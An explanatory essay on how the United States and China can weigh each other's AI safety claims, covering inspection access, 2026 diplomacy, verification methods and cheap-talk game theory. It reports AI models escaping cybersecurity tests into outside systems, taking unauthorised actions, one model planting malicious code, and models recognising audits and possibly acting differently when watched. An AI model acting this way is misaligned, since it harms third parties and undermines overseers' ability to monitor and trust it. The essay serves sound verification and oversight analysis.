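# Judging a rival state's AI safety claims without access to its models

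## Who can inspect which models

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), asymmetric transparency means that each state can examine the AI models its own developers build but not those of a rival state. A model here is the trained program behind a chatbot or software agent. The problem is most serious between the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models. Each country could suffer if the other's models helped attackers break into computer networks or escaped human control, so each has a reason to care about the other's safety claims, which are statements that a model, or the way a company builds and uses it, meets a stated safety standard. Neither country can enter the other's laboratories to check these claims.

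Game theorists study decisions that depend on what other people know and do, and a household example can introduce their terms for this situation. A plumber tells a householder that the pipes behind a newly tiled wall are sound. The plumber, who makes the claim, is the sender, and the householder, who must decide how far to believe it, is the receiver. The sender's type is whether the plumber is careful or careless, which the householder cannot see. The prior is the probability the householder first assigns to the pipes being sound, perhaps from dealing with other plumbers. Then a neighbour mentions that the same plumber's work next door leaked within a month. The householder now thinks the pipes are less likely to be sound, and this revised probability is the posterior.

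When a Chinese company or ministry declares a model safe, Washington has to judge the claim, and Beijing has to do the same for claims by American companies and agencies. Even a government that vouches for a model may know little about it, because it can have limited knowledge of what happens in its own country's laboratories.

### What each government can see

The table gives the position in December 2026.

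| Government | Whose models | What it can see | Route | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American | Leading closed models, under test; some tests are classified | Voluntary agreements; executive order of June 2026 | Before and after release |
| United States | Chinese | Downloadable models; answers from public services | No permission needed | After release |
| China | Chinese | Company filings and security assessments | Compulsory registration of public services | Before public launch |
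| China | American | Downloadable models, though the leading ones are closed; published test reports | No right of access | After release |
| United Kingdom | British and American | Models under test at the AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Before and after release |
| United Kingdom | Chinese | Downloadable models; answers from public services | No permission needed | After release |
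| European Union | Any offered in the EU | Documents; evaluations by the AI Office | AI Act, compulsory | Mainly after release |
| European Union | Any not offered in the EU | Downloadable models | No permission needed | After release |

The American government probably has the most access to models, and on paper developers grant it voluntarily. Its main technical evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the two countries' AI bureaucracies, records that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. CAISI cannot license a model or hold up its release. Under a narrower arrangement, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear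 and radiological proliferation risk in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order meant to let the security agencies see new models earlier. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to write a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to a law firm's summary, McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. Under this framework, developers give the government access to the models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The order creates no power to license models or to demand clearance, as Alston & Bird's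 *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* stresses.

In practice, the American government has more power over domestic developers than the order's voluntary terms suggest. In the same month, it used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to users the federal government had vetted. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor will think hard before refusing a request for early access.

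A foreign government learns almost nothing from the US testing framework. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The benchmark is classified because a public threshold might reveal what American agencies know about cyber attack and defence. Officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the agencies implemented the order. So if Washington announces that a model has passed government testing, Beijing cannot learn what the test or the pass mark was, and some allied officials may not be able to either.

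In China, by contrast, inspection is compulsory but less certain to reveal the dangers in question. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content and data, runs a filing and registration system that Asia Society calls the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. Developers of foundational language models must complete a security assessment. The rules behind the system, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only studies or uses in-house. The CAC deals with public opinion, content and data, which are not closely related to whether a model can build a cyberweapon or resist being shut down.

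No Chinese body clearly has the job of evaluating frontier risks, the dangers peculiar to the most capable models. The industry ministry writes technical standards, the planning commission steers investment, and the police and the state security ministry handle cyber threats. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the expertise and the rank to direct the others. China does have an official list of the risks in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. It covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, as well as loss of control. China also has capable testers, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, although several of its members do.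 Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese evaluators work inside the companies as closely as CAISI's do.

The parts of the Chinese state most likely to test models in secret are also the least visible to outsiders, so someone in Beijing may have inspected a model even though no public evaluator exists. But without a public evaluator, a foreign recipient of a safety claim has no obvious institution that could settle it, and a Chinese official who calls a model safe may be repeating the company's own opinion.

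The two governments also look for different things. The American order is mainly about hacking, while the Chinese filing system developed from controls on online information. A model could meet either government's requirements without being tested for much of what the other worries about.

Britain and the European Union can inspect some models as third parties. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes some of its findings. In August 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Chinese readers could use that report too, which makes the institute one of their few independent sources on closed American models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August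 2026, the office can enforce these powers with fines. The powers apply to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. They do not cover developers that stay out of Europe, or research and testing before a model reaches the market.

### Closed models and open ones

The asymmetry in access comes partly from closed laboratories and partly from how companies release their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models on their own computers and let customers send questions to the models. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and test. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

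An American agency can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it without asking permission. A Chinese agency can at most query the best American models from outside, and even that is difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Measured by access to released models, the United States is better informed than China, which doesn't fit the common picture of an open America and a secretive China.

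But developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and code private, so downloading a model reveals little about how the company built it or what the company noticed and fixed along the way. It also reveals nothing about the company's unreleased models or how the released one is used in practice. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, says much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to act by itself. Two companies can run identical weights with very different permissions and get very different results.

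Openness also changes what a safety claim can cover. The developer of a closed model can restrict its users and tighten the safeguards after release, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A Chinese company may truthfully say that the open-weight model it released refuses dangerous requests, but the claim will not hold for altered copies circulating a week later. A claim about a closed American model can stay true for longer, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

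In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The US government has so far built its testing around closed models. Its new framework excludes open models and depends on developers' cooperation, which the government does not expect from laboratories in adversary countries. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said of two leading Chinese models, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

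### How each capital reads the other's claims

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives the fullest recent statement of the view from Beijing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong's test case is Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company gave only to selected institutions in April 2026 and made more widely available later, after adding safeguards. Americans presented this as responsible conduct. Dong points out that someone first had to classify Mythos as dangerous, largely using standards that American institutions wrote for American products. When Mythos was later judged "safe for release", outsiders could not tell whether the developer had decided this alone or together with those institutions. According to Dong, access also followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

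Dong accepts that the risks are real, but objects that the same vocabulary ("safety case", "frontier threshold") both describes a real danger and justifies shutting out a competitor, so a listener abroad cannot tell which purpose it serves. In the terms introduced above, two different types of sender make the same statement.

The charge of opacity is hard to answer while the American framework stays unpublished. The charge about camps is weaker as it stands, because Dong compares no safety records. The article is also lopsided, describing the faults of American evaluation at length but giving the Chinese side's weakness one sentence. In it, Dong concedes that even a sincere promise of safety does little to reassure Washington when no outsider can verify it. This is still a notable concession from a scholar in Beijing. Dong then argues that the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating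 has the order wrong, and that rivals should begin with checks that work when trust is scarce, as they did in Cold War arms control.

Press accounts from September 2026 show how little each side had come to trust the other. On 8 September, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on another model's output), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If the agencies are right, Chinese firms have sent a great many queries to American models despite the restrictions, but to copy the models' abilities rather than check their safety.

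Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower AI development on safety grounds. He wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, in part by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News. A Chinese reader could reasonably see that the safety argument and the competitive one led to the same chip controls. Some Chinese commentators went further and attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, Asia Times reported.

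Chinese researchers argue, correctly, that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily take this for an attempt to get American technology. American agencies work closely with the leading companies to test their models. Asia Society observes that this reinforces Beijing's belief that the companies are becoming part of the national security state. The testing that helps Washington understand American models therefore makes its assurances about them less credible in Beijing.

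### The talks of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk, mostly about warning each other when something goes wrong. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, lapsed after the American presidency changed hands. Its one concrete result came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, President Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

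On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews 2026) compares the two official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

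Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Dong's at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism made specifically for AI crises, and that it requires only a recognition of shared weakness, not prior trust. Such lines have a patchy record. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to Washington, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Even a working channel would not let either side inspect anything, because it carries only what the sender knows and chooses to report. In both countries, the company involved will usually know about an incident first, but the companies so far have no part in the channel.

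In a speech on 10 November, ahead of the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews (2026) reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. If they shared methods, each state would at least know what the other means by a pass, but not whether it had run the test honestly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

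Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Neither account mentions any exchange of testing methods. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges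 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce still to settle.

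## Breaking a safety claim into parts that can be checked

If Washington and Beijing start exchanging testing methods, each will still have to work out what a test result shows about a particular model. The word "safe" is little help because it can describe either a model too weak to do serious damage or a strong model that behaves well, and the two need quite different evidence.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency from arms control. The agency works inside countries to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. In arms control, governments check each other by comparing what they observe with limits they have both accepted. The United States and China have accepted no such limits on AI models. Until they do, whoever makes a safety claim has to provide the standard by making the claim precise enough that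 evidence could show it to be false.

### Six claims about one model

Suppose that a Chinese company has built Plover, an invented model that writes software and can work as an agent for hours at a time. Plover is a closed model. The Chinese foreign ministry tells Washington that Plover is safe. Spelled out, this could mean six things:

1. Capability: Plover cannot break into a well-defended network, even with a skilled person helping it.
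2. Tendency: when Plover works as an agent, it does not deceive its users or exceed the permissions they gave it.
3. Safeguards: the filters around Plover stop customers from using it for cyberattacks, including customers who try to trick the filters.
4. Identity: the Plover that customers use is the one that evaluators tested.
5. Process: the company trained and tested Plover in the way it describes.
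6. Completeness: the company is not keeping back a stronger model.

If Plover cannot break into a network, it matters less whether its filters work, but if it can, safety depends on both its behaviour and its filters. If customers are using a different version from the one tested, the results for capability, tendency and safeguards are for the wrong model.

To support the capability claim, testers have to push Plover as hard as a determined attacker would. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists several kinds of evidence in a June progress report, including eight open-ended challenges (in one, the model tries to hack METR's own infrastructure), public information about what AI has done in the real world, and "noteworthy absences of evidence". A test can support a claim of incapacity only while models still fail it. Anthropic's models no longer fail the company's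 best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Plover's developer and a Chinese evaluator such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory could hold the evidence on Plover. An American agency with a customer account could disprove the claim by getting Plover to carry out an attack, but it could not prove the claim, because a failed attempt may only mean that filters blocked it or the agency used the wrong instructions.

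Evidence on tendency can come from audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after something goes wrong, the three activities that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine in *Loss of Oversight*. Plover's developer would hold nearly all of this evidence and might not know everything it contained. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer may therefore sincerely report no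 incidents when some have occurred, and preparing records for an outsider may help it find them.

The useful evidence for the safeguards claim is a record of attacks on the filters and a record of when each filter was running. The second is easy to overlook. According to the security commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (programs that screen requests) that it had not noticed earlier. American testers could check Plover's filters fairly well by opening an account and trying to get around them, but they would still have to consider whether the company applies the same filters to customers in China.

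Identity is easier to check. The company can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in its data centre. The company and the data centre's operator could both hold this evidence. The harness matters too, so the claim has to specify the software and permissions that evaluators used.

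Training logs, internal messages and employee testimony could support the process claim. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, discusses lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its own process. The company had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of honest reasoning. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. An outsider with only the finished model would have had little chance of spotting either lapse.

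Completeness is the hardest claim to support, because it asserts that no undeclared models exist. The best evidence would be a list of the company's training runs that accounts for all of its computing power. The company's managers would have such a list, and a cloud provider or a government agency might have parts of it. A foreign government that does not trust the list has to search for undeclared models by other means. Such models are a real possibility, since companies do use models they have not released. For example, Anthropic's risk assessment covers one identified only as "Model 2".

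That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), also shows how a developer divides up a claim in practice. The part on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims with several sub-claims, and Anthropic attaches a rough probability to most of them. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Another of the eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has thought of the ways things could go wrong. Plover's developer would need to make a similar claim, because its six assurances cover only the dangers it thought of.

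### Matching the claims to methods of checking

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the United States and China could check each other's commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three approaches to verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers regard the three as complementary and warn that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

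The approaches correspond roughly to methods in an earlier brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Oversight relies on people, such as auditors with access to a company or employees with legal protection for reporting wrongdoing. Proof relies on records that are hard to falsify, possibly with cryptography that lets a recipient confirm a fact without seeing the secrets behind it. Infrastructure means the chips and data centres, which can provide evidence of what a developer ran on them.

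The table applies the three approaches to Plover.

| Claim | Most suitable approach | What it could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Oversight, with proof of the scores | Testers tried hard, and the scores are genuine | Whether a cleverer attacker would get more out of Plover |
| Tendency | Oversight | How Plover behaved in audits and in use | Whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test |
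| Safeguards | Oversight, including attacks from outside | Which attacks failed | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Identity | Proof and infrastructure | The same weights are running in the data centre | What the surrounding software allows |
| Process | Oversight, backed by proof and infrastructure | Records, staff and computing logs agree | Work that the company left out of its records |
| Completeness | Infrastructure | Declared training runs account for the known chips | Chips that nobody declared |

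Proof and infrastructure are strongest for claims about what the company did. The UN board lists similar things that people can verify now or soon: how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where that computing power is located, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety protocols. But the board notes that many properties of the models are hard to verify directly, "even by their own developers". Washington mostly wants to know about those properties. A flawless proof that Plover passed a test adds little if the test was poor, and deciding whether it was poor takes people with access and judgement.

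### What METR could and could not settle

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its safety evidence than most developers have, so it is a good case for studying how much access achieves. In October 2026 METR reviewed the company's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, which is far from full access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

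METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The company's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended aims) did less to persuade the reviewers. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The equivalent for Plover would be to accept the capability claim and reserve judgement on tendency and safeguards. Such an assurance does not last long, because the developer's next model will probably be more capable.

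The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader in Beijing has only the public version, so they would tend to overestimate the monitoring even if every sentence in that version were true.

Fuller access might not have settled the question. METR had much fuller access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed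 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Careful people with access to the same material could still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers include Chinese laboratories, so Anthropic has the most reason to withhold from Beijing the evidence most likely to persuade it.

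An evaluator can also accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how people used the model, and in summarizing it the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A foreign government can also look for such public reports.

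Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its agreement to mean much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, pointing out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties do not decide its findings, but they do not answer the point about authority. After its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. A government judging a rival's developer has to allow for that possibility from the start.

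### Models that recognise a test

Even with access to the company, evidence about a model's tendencies has a further weakness, because a model that recognises an audit may behave differently in it. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical study behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly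 detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought, so the 96% figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to get closer to that measurement by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audits.

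Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, so the direction of its effect matters. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing in the test is real.

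Good behaviour deserves less weight. Suppose an American analyst is initially 70% confident that Plover has no tendency to deceive its users. Suppose also that half of all audits would expose a deceptive Plover and that an honest one would never fail an audit. After one clean audit, the analyst's confidence should rise to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 82%.

Now suppose a deceptive Plover recognises 96% of audits and behaves perfectly in all of those. Auditors catch it in half of the remaining 4%, so it passes 98% of the time. The posterior after a clean audit is then 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.98), which is still about 70%. This is a worst case, since it uses AISI's figure and assumes that Plover changes its behaviour whenever it suspects an audit. But it shows that an analyst could learn almost nothing from a thorough and honest audit.

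Specialists disagree on how close reality is to the worst case. When testers replayed the July incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which built the models, and AISI, which works closely with Anthropic, disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

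### The limit on a claim sent abroad

Evaluators in Shanghai would have the same difficulties with Plover. Suppose they get the weights, the logs and full access to the building, and honestly conclude that there is a 75% chance that Plover has no tendency to deceive its users. Even if the foreign ministry passes this on and Washington fully believes it, Washington has no reason to go above 75% without evidence of its own. A cryptographic proof of the test results, or a chip that reports which model the evaluators ran, could remove the suspicion that someone had tampered with the evidence, but neither would reduce the evaluators' own doubt.

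The figure may be lower in China in practice, since Asia Society found no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with companies as American evaluators do. But if Plover were an open-weight model, American testers could run their own experiments on it and might learn things its developer did not know.

The limit on Washington's confidence also differs from claim to claim. The company can be almost certain which weights it is running, so with suitable proof Washington could be too, but nobody, including the company, can be nearly as sure that Plover will not deceive anyone. A ministry that wants Washington to take its claims seriously would do better to name the version, the tests, the date and the evaluators' remaining doubts than to promise good behaviour. If it declares that Plover will never deceive its users, it is claiming more certainty than METR had about Anthropic's models after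 reading Anthropic's internal report. An American official can discount that extra certainty without deciding whether the ministry is honest.

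## Weighing a rival's statements, disclosures and silences

The ministry's honesty still matters, but its bare statement that Plover is safe is weak evidence. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk can carry some information, and how much depends on how often a developer with an unsafe model would say the same thing.

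Suppose an American analyst thinks Plover is as likely as not to meet a stated safety standard, which is a prior of 0.5. Developers whose models meet the standard announce it 95% of the time. Developers whose models fall short announce it 80% of the time, either because they have not looked closely or because they are lying. When Plover's developer makes the announcement, the posterior is

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

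The analyst has learned almost nothing from the announcement. A test result checked by someone the analyst trusts would be more informative. If safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20), or about 0.83. Developers of safe models also make the announcement 95% of the time, so the test is more informative only because unsafe models seldom pass it, while their developers usually make the announcement.

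The 80% is a guess, since nobody has measured how often developers of unsafe models call them safe, but other guesses lead to the same conclusion. At 60% the announcement would raise the analyst's belief to 61%, and at 95% it would not raise it. The prior makes a bigger difference. An official who starts at 10% gets to about 12% after the announcement and only about 35% after the checked test.

On the same figures, a developer with a safe model stays silent 5% of the time and one with an unsafe model 20% of the time, so if Plover's developer says nothing, the analyst's probability that the model is safe should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. When almost every developer makes a statement, the statement is weak evidence and its absence can be much stronger.

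### How vague honest talk has to be

Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. Two friends trying to meet, for example, gain nothing by lying about where they will be. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver should ignore everything the sender says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between, where the two sides' wishes partly overlap. It finds that the sender can convey only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver generally learns more when the two sides want more similar things.

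Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, contains a standard example, adapted here to a scale of 0 to 100. Plover's true safety is a number on that scale, with every number equally likely. Washington wants its trust in Plover to match the number. Beijing knows the number and wants Washington's trust to be 10 points above it. Beijing doesn't want more trust than that, because an accident with a model that foreigners trusted far too much would also hurt China. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between Washington's actual trust and the level that side wants.

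Beijing cannot simply report the number. If Washington took the reports at face value, Beijing would add 10 to each, and Washington would learn to subtract. But Beijing can truthfully say "low" or "high" if the line between them is in the right place. Call the line t. On hearing "low", Washington sets its trust at the middle of the low range, t/2, and on hearing "high" it sets it at (t + 100)/2. When Plover sits exactly on the line, Beijing wants trust of t + 10 and must have no preference between the two words. So t + 10 has to lie halfway between the two levels of trust:

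t + 10 = t/2 + 25, which gives t = 30.

Washington's trust is now 15 if Beijing reports "low" and 65 if it reports "high". If Plover's true number is 20, Beijing would like trust of 30. The truthful report, "low", leaves trust 15 points below that, and "high" would put it 35 points above, so Beijing tells the truth.

Suppose Beijing rates each model's safety as "low" or "high" on a scale of 0 to 100, and wants Washington to trust each model b points more than it deserves. The line between the two labels then falls at 50 − 2b. Once b reaches 25, the line is at zero, so every model counts as "high" and Washington learns nothing from the label. If b is only 5, Beijing can use three ranges, with lines at about 13 and 47. The top range is always the widest, so a state that wants to look good can be fairly exact about bad news, while its good news covers half the scale or more. An analyst should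 therefore give more weight to a Chinese ministry's admission that a model has a particular fault than to its statement that another model is safe.

In practice Washington does not know how far Beijing's interests differ from its own, and it may assume the worst. It is also always possible that the receiver ignores the sender and the sender, knowing this, talks without regard to the facts, which theorists call babbling. Under Crawford and Sobel's assumptions, both sides expect to do better when talk is as informative as it can be, so a sender that wants to be heard has a reason to bring their interests closer together. One way is to discuss safety separately from trade. Bessent and He Lifeng left chip export controls out of their September discussion of AI incidents, which should have made it easier for each to believe the other. If Beijing offered the safety of its models as a reason to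 lift those controls, it would want them lifted whether or not the models were safe, so Washington would learn nothing from the claim.

Comparisons can also be credible when praise is not. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller cannot credibly call both goods excellent but can say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Washington might likewise believe a ministry that named the riskier of two Chinese models, as long as Beijing did not mind which one Washington restricted. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight preference for selling one good could determine which one the seller calls better.

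### Governments and third countries that vouch

A government that vouches for its own companies usually has something to gain from foreign trust, such as exports or an end to restrictions. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that Chinese state certification speeds up the use of AI at home, where the government controls supply and demand, but is not credible in Europe or allied markets. Procurement officers there cannot justify a purchase with a certificate their stakeholders do not recognise. Nguyen expects independently validated models to sell for higher prices in fields such as health care and finance.

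The essay offers no figures on how foreign buyers treat Chinese certificates, and it aims to persuade Washington that trustworthy certification would give American firms an advantage, so a reader in Beijing may discount it. But Nguyen also concedes that, on the American side, the people who test advanced models get most of their money from a small group of like-minded philanthropists and from the laboratories whose models they test.

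A certifier's approval is evidence that a model is safe only if the certifier refuses unsafe models more often than safe ones. Washington's action against Fable 5 showed that it will restrict an American model, but the decision was not based on a formal test, so Beijing cannot infer what standard other American models have met. When the Chinese foreign ministry repeats a developer's assurance, Washington should not count the repetition as further evidence unless the ministry would have kept quiet about a model it doubted.

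A state could rely on a third country's evaluator, but *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) gives a reason to hesitate before choosing the most neutral one available. The paper treats mediation between hostile states as cheap talk and compares two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe the warning, though it was true. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milosevic, and the Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. He accepted NATO's terms.

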